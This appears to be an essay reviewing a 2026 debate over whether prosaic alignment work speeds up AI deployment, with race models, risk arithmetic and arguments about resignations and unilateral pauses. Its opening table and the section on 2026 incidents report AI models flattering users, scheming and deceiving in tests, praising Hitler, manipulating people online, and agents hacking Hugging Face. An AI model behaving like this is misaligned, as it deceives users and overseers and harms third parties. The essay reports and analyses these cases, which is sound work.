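| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | OpenAI went back to the previous version | None for ChatGPT itself |
| Claude Opus 4, early 2025 | An early version schemed and deceived so often in tests that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against deploying it | Anthropic trained it further and released a later version in May | Unknown |
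| Grok, July 2025 | It praised Hitler on the social network X | xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies | None for Grok 4, which xAI launched the next day |

GPT-4 is the critics' best example, since six months is a long time in this industry. But Microsoft released Sydney, a version of the same model, about a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, and kept it online with a crude limit on the length of conversations. The six months also included work that any product needs, so poor alignment delayed GPT-4 by six months at most.

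The incidents of 2026 were more serious. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra but released the model only weeks later, by mid-September. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that there were concerns that Astra's misbehaviour would be harder to monitor. If the attack on Hugging Face delayed Astra at all, the delay was probably short.

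Regulators outside a company can stop its product, as California did with Cruise's driverless cars. In October 2023, one of Cruise's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. Italy's data protection authority has also stopped a chatbot, though only briefly and only in Italy. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there until late April. The authority's complaints mainly concerned privacy and the lack of age checks.

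Companies have little reason to announce that they shelved a badly behaved model, so there may have been many more delays than outsiders know about. They also have a reason to blame safety for delays with other causes, such as a shortage of servers. Still, the known cases support the claim that faults which embarrass a company in front of its customers delay it by a few days to a few months. They don't support the stronger claim that companies cannot deploy models that misbehave.

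### Cheap fixes and warning shots

Halberstadt thinks the strong claim is naive. In *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), he predicts that companies without good alignment methods would "find cheap tricks that appear to work" and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. He argues that companies have too much money at stake to slow down without regulation.

Microsoft's limit on conversations and Google's decision to switch off images of people are simple fixes of this kind. They kept the products on sale but made them worse. Good alignment therefore still speeds up the industry to the extent that customers will pay more for a product without such restrictions. The difference is probably larger for agents than for chatbots, because a simple way to make an unreliable agent safe is to have a person approve every action, which removes much of the reason to buy an agent.

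A commenter, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, asked whether Halberstadt would change his mind if prosaic alignment already consisted of cheap tricks. Halberstadt answered that his argument would be moot if all techniques worked equally well, but that they plainly did not. He supports work that only raises good behaviour from 90% to 99%.

Raising agents' reliability from 90% to 99% would also reduce the number of warnings. Suppose agents get 10,000 opportunities a year to do something alarming. At 90% reliability they take 1,000, and at 99% they take 100. That still leaves plenty of warnings, and if companies respond by using ten times as many agents, the number returns to 1,000. Alignment would hide warnings more completely if it removed minor misbehaviour but not a rare, catastrophic kind.

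It is also unclear how much warnings achieve. The attack on Hugging Face was about as clear a warning as the critics could have expected. It contributed to resignations, and the heads of several AI companies then called for a slowdown, but OpenAI released a stronger model within weeks. The critics can fairly reply that a public movement takes longer to grow.

### When safer technology raises the total risk

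Economists and political scientists have built models of technology races that help separate these effects. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published one of the best known, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2013. In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus *s*. The fastest team builds the AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

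A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the other team must cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and winning like that is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore stay in front only while

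*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. A longer lead raises safety too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can make the race more dangerous, as can better information about each team's progress.

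This model supports the case for prosaic alignment. If better methods halve the speed a team must give up for each unit of safety, the limit becomes 2Δ / *e*, and the leader can be twice as safe. But in the model, the teams are already racing and one of them will deploy exactly once. The critics say alignment changes how hard companies race and how often they deploy.

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe came closer to addressing that question in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models two rivals who trade safety against performance. They found that in some conditions safer technology increases total risk, because rivals compete harder when they have less to fear from an accident.

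An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A company must decide whether to race the leading company. A race would have a 60% chance of ending in disaster. If the company stays out, the leader can take its time, and the chance of disaster is only 6%. The company would win half of the races that don't end in disaster, and it values its own success at 1 and the leader's at 0.4.

- Racing is worth 0.4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.28.
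- Staying out is worth 0.94 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the company stays out and the total risk is 6%.

Now suppose that safety researchers halve both risks, to 30% and 3%. Racing becomes worth 0.49 and staying out 0.39, so the company joins the race. The total risk rises from 6% to 30%, even though the technology is twice as safe. If researchers cut the risk of a race much further, to 5%, everyone is better off than at the start. In this example the danger comes from partial success, which is what critics expect from prosaic alignment.

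The same thing can happen without a new competitor if companies deploy more often. When each of *n* deployments has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Risk of each deployment | Number of deployments | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 18% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 1% | 20 | 18% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% |

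If companies would otherwise make 10 deployments, halving the risk of each one lowers the total risk only if they make fewer than about 20. More generally, when the risks are small, safer technology raises the total risk if the number of deployments grows by a larger factor than the risk of each one falls.

The estimates from the dispute over RLHF suggest growth well below that limit. If the ten deployments would have taken two years, or about ten weeks each, even Habryka's highest estimate for ChatGPT, 16 weeks, leaves time for at most two more in the same period. Twelve deployments at 1% give a total risk of 11%, still far below 18%. To triple the number, alignment would have to make possible uses that companies would otherwise have avoided, such as giving agents control of bank accounts or power stations.

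But these calculations assume that alignment makes every model safer. If it works on today's models and fails on stronger ones, as the critics expect, a few extra deployments would cancel the benefit. Ten deployments with a 1% risk each, followed by five more at the old 2%, give a total risk of 18%, the same as ten deployments without alignment work. The critics' case therefore depends more on whether the methods will work on stronger models than on the exact size of the speed-up.

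### Using today's models to align stronger ones

Halberstadt agrees with the critics that prosaic alignment won't transfer to a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself, but he supports the work because he doesn't think it needs to transfer. People have worked on the theory of alignment for years without coming close to a solution, but in November 2026 an AI aligned only by prosaic methods helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. He expects that if humanity survives without a pause, it will be because somebody asked a successor to today's models to solve alignment. Prosaic alignment only has to keep models safe and trustworthy until then, which might be just a couple more model generations.

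The comparison is imperfect because a computer can check every step of a proof and the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis was clear, while alignment researchers have no agreed statement to prove. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that people will often miss mistakes in alignment research done by AI. Halberstadt partly anticipates this problem, and wants today's theorists to break alignment down into concrete mathematical questions that models can work on later. Someone would still have to judge whether the answers make a real system safe.

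### Who would take the jobs

In an earlier post, Halberstadt considered whether people worried about extinction should refuse alignment jobs at AI companies. He argued that refusing achieves nothing, because many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the job will go to someone equally good who doesn't care about existential risk. He added that an insider can influence decisions and, if necessary, resign in public. He advised people to announce in advance what would make them leave, so that their friends can hold them to it.

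The commenter RationalElf pointed out that this argument could support the boycott. If someone just as good will do the same work, the worried person can leave for other needed work without harming alignment. RationalElf doubted the premise, because alignment jobs at these companies sometimes stay empty or go to clearly weaker candidates. Places such as METR are also short of talent and probably need people who care about the risk. RationalElf thought METR's staff may do more good per person than most companies' alignment teams. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR in 2026.

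Halberstadt answered that the replacement would be equally talented but would work on different things. He said that someone unconcerned about extinction would concentrate on getting the current model released, while a worried researcher would look for methods that might work on more advanced models. This is a better argument than his original one, and it fits the choice reading because it makes the effect of alignment work depend on who chooses the projects. However, it assumes that employees have a lot of freedom to choose, and a company with a release date has a strong reason to put its alignment staff on the current model, whatever they would prefer.

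He also limited his advice to people whose alternative is a job outside AI safety, as his own is. That removes most of his disagreement with RationalElf. He raises a harder problem in a footnote, which is that the same reasoning would justify taking a job in capabilities research. He admits he has no clear-cut answer, and relies on the judgment that capabilities research is obviously bad while prosaic alignment is borderline.

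### Against SURA

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, shifted the argument from jobs to strategy. In *Against SURA*, published on 31 October 2026, he compares two kinds of plan. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, hopefully for decades. Under Plan C, which is for a world where nobody can arrange a pause, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can. They then stop together and use their lead for alignment research, with help from AI systems just short of superintelligence. They release an aligned superintelligence just before a less careful rival catches up.

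Alexander prefers Plan A but wants to keep Plan C as a backup. He objects to a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under SURA, careful companies and countries must stop whether or not anyone else does, and their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. He thinks this would greatly reduce Plan C's chance of success while adding little or nothing to the chance of Plan A.

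The value of that trade depends on how well Plan C would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. If Plan C gives a 40% chance without a pause, the overall chance of survival is 50%. If resignations then cut Plan C's chance by a twentieth, to 38%, they must raise the chance of a pause by about three percentage points to make up for it. If Plan C gives only a 10% chance, cutting that by a twentieth does little damage, and raising the chance of a pause by about half a percentage point is enough. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause therefore have good reason to favour resignations.

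Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that much of humanity's chance of survival may lie in worlds without a pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that moderate forms of SURA harm Plan C at all, and expects them to help it on balance. He also thinks loud resignations obviously work. The response to Coxon's resignation is some evidence for that, but it is weaker evidence about alignment staff in general, since the fiftieth resignation will attract much less attention than the first.

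Geoffrey Irving objected that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving describes a company that stops its capabilities research and moves the staff to alignment and products. If nobody else pauses, the company resumes training. Such a pause would also weaken the link between alignment work and faster AI, because alignment work can't speed up the next model while the company isn't training one. Alignment work could still bring in money that pays for later training.

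Plan C depends on a company having a lead that it can give up to work on safety. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sides with Alexander because he thinks companies can take burdensome precautions only while they are ahead of their competitors. (Decker's post is sponsored by Mechanize, an AI company, though he says his views are independent of it.) This is consistent with the race model, in which safety rises with Δ. But CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is following something like Plan C and will probably end up with a lead of less than a month. That would leave very little time for a problem that researchers haven't solved in years. CA23 does credit Anthropic with having models that misbehave less than OpenAI's and with probably improving some competitors' safety practices.

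### Buterin's answer

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he recalls that Alexander once urged people to prefer "asymmetric weapons", meaning methods, such as logical argument, that work better for those who are right. Violence, by contrast, serves both sides equally well. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because any group that believes in its own goodness can use it to justify racing ahead. He also thinks that in practice it amounts to openly trying to dominate AI.

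This matters for safety as well as ethics because of the role of enmity (*e*) in the race model. If every company believes a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, *e* is close to 1 and a small lead adds hardly any safety. Talk of careful companies beating careless ones may raise *e*, even if it is accurate.

Alexander replied that he too prefers bargaining. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies, though he accepts that they may fail to arrange one. But he argued that if bargaining fails, the better side doesn't have to surrender. He would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

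Ben Pace, who quotes this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), thinks the comparisons leave out the danger that the better side creates. In one of his own comparisons, a country races to stockpile nuclear weapons so that it can threaten the world before a worse country does, even though firing more than 100 of them would kill everyone. Pace's comparison is closer to a company that trains frontier models, because each additional racer adds to the risk for everyone. Alexander's is closer to an alignment researcher at such a company, if the research does more to make the company's models safer than to speed up their development.

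### Where positions moved

Several people changed their views, or at least their emphasis, during the autumn. Amodei went from competing on safety to asking for a slower pace. Halberstadt described prosaic alignment as a borderline case on 24 November. Five days later he called it one of the most important areas to work on and said his confidence in this had recently risen. Irving notes that Alexander admits, deep in his post, that he is arguing against a weak version of the unilateral pause.

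Seth Herd and a writer called cousin_it shifted their positions most clearly. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), they privately exchanged statements and revised them in response to each other until both were ready to publish. Their previous debate had not brought their views closer, but this time each convinced the other on many points and their positions converged a lot. They were discussing how to divide money and effort, which allows for compromise more easily than whether to resign.

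The next day, Herd commented on Halberstadt's second post that the arguments against prosaic alignment are emotionally appealing but don't hold up under serious analysis. He thinks alignment research could help a lot and only slightly interferes with efforts to slow AI down, so people should do both. He added that he had never seen anyone weigh the two sides at length and conclude that independent alignment research should stop. Much of the criticism that autumn, however, concerned work inside the companies, where the employer decides which failures to fix before a release.
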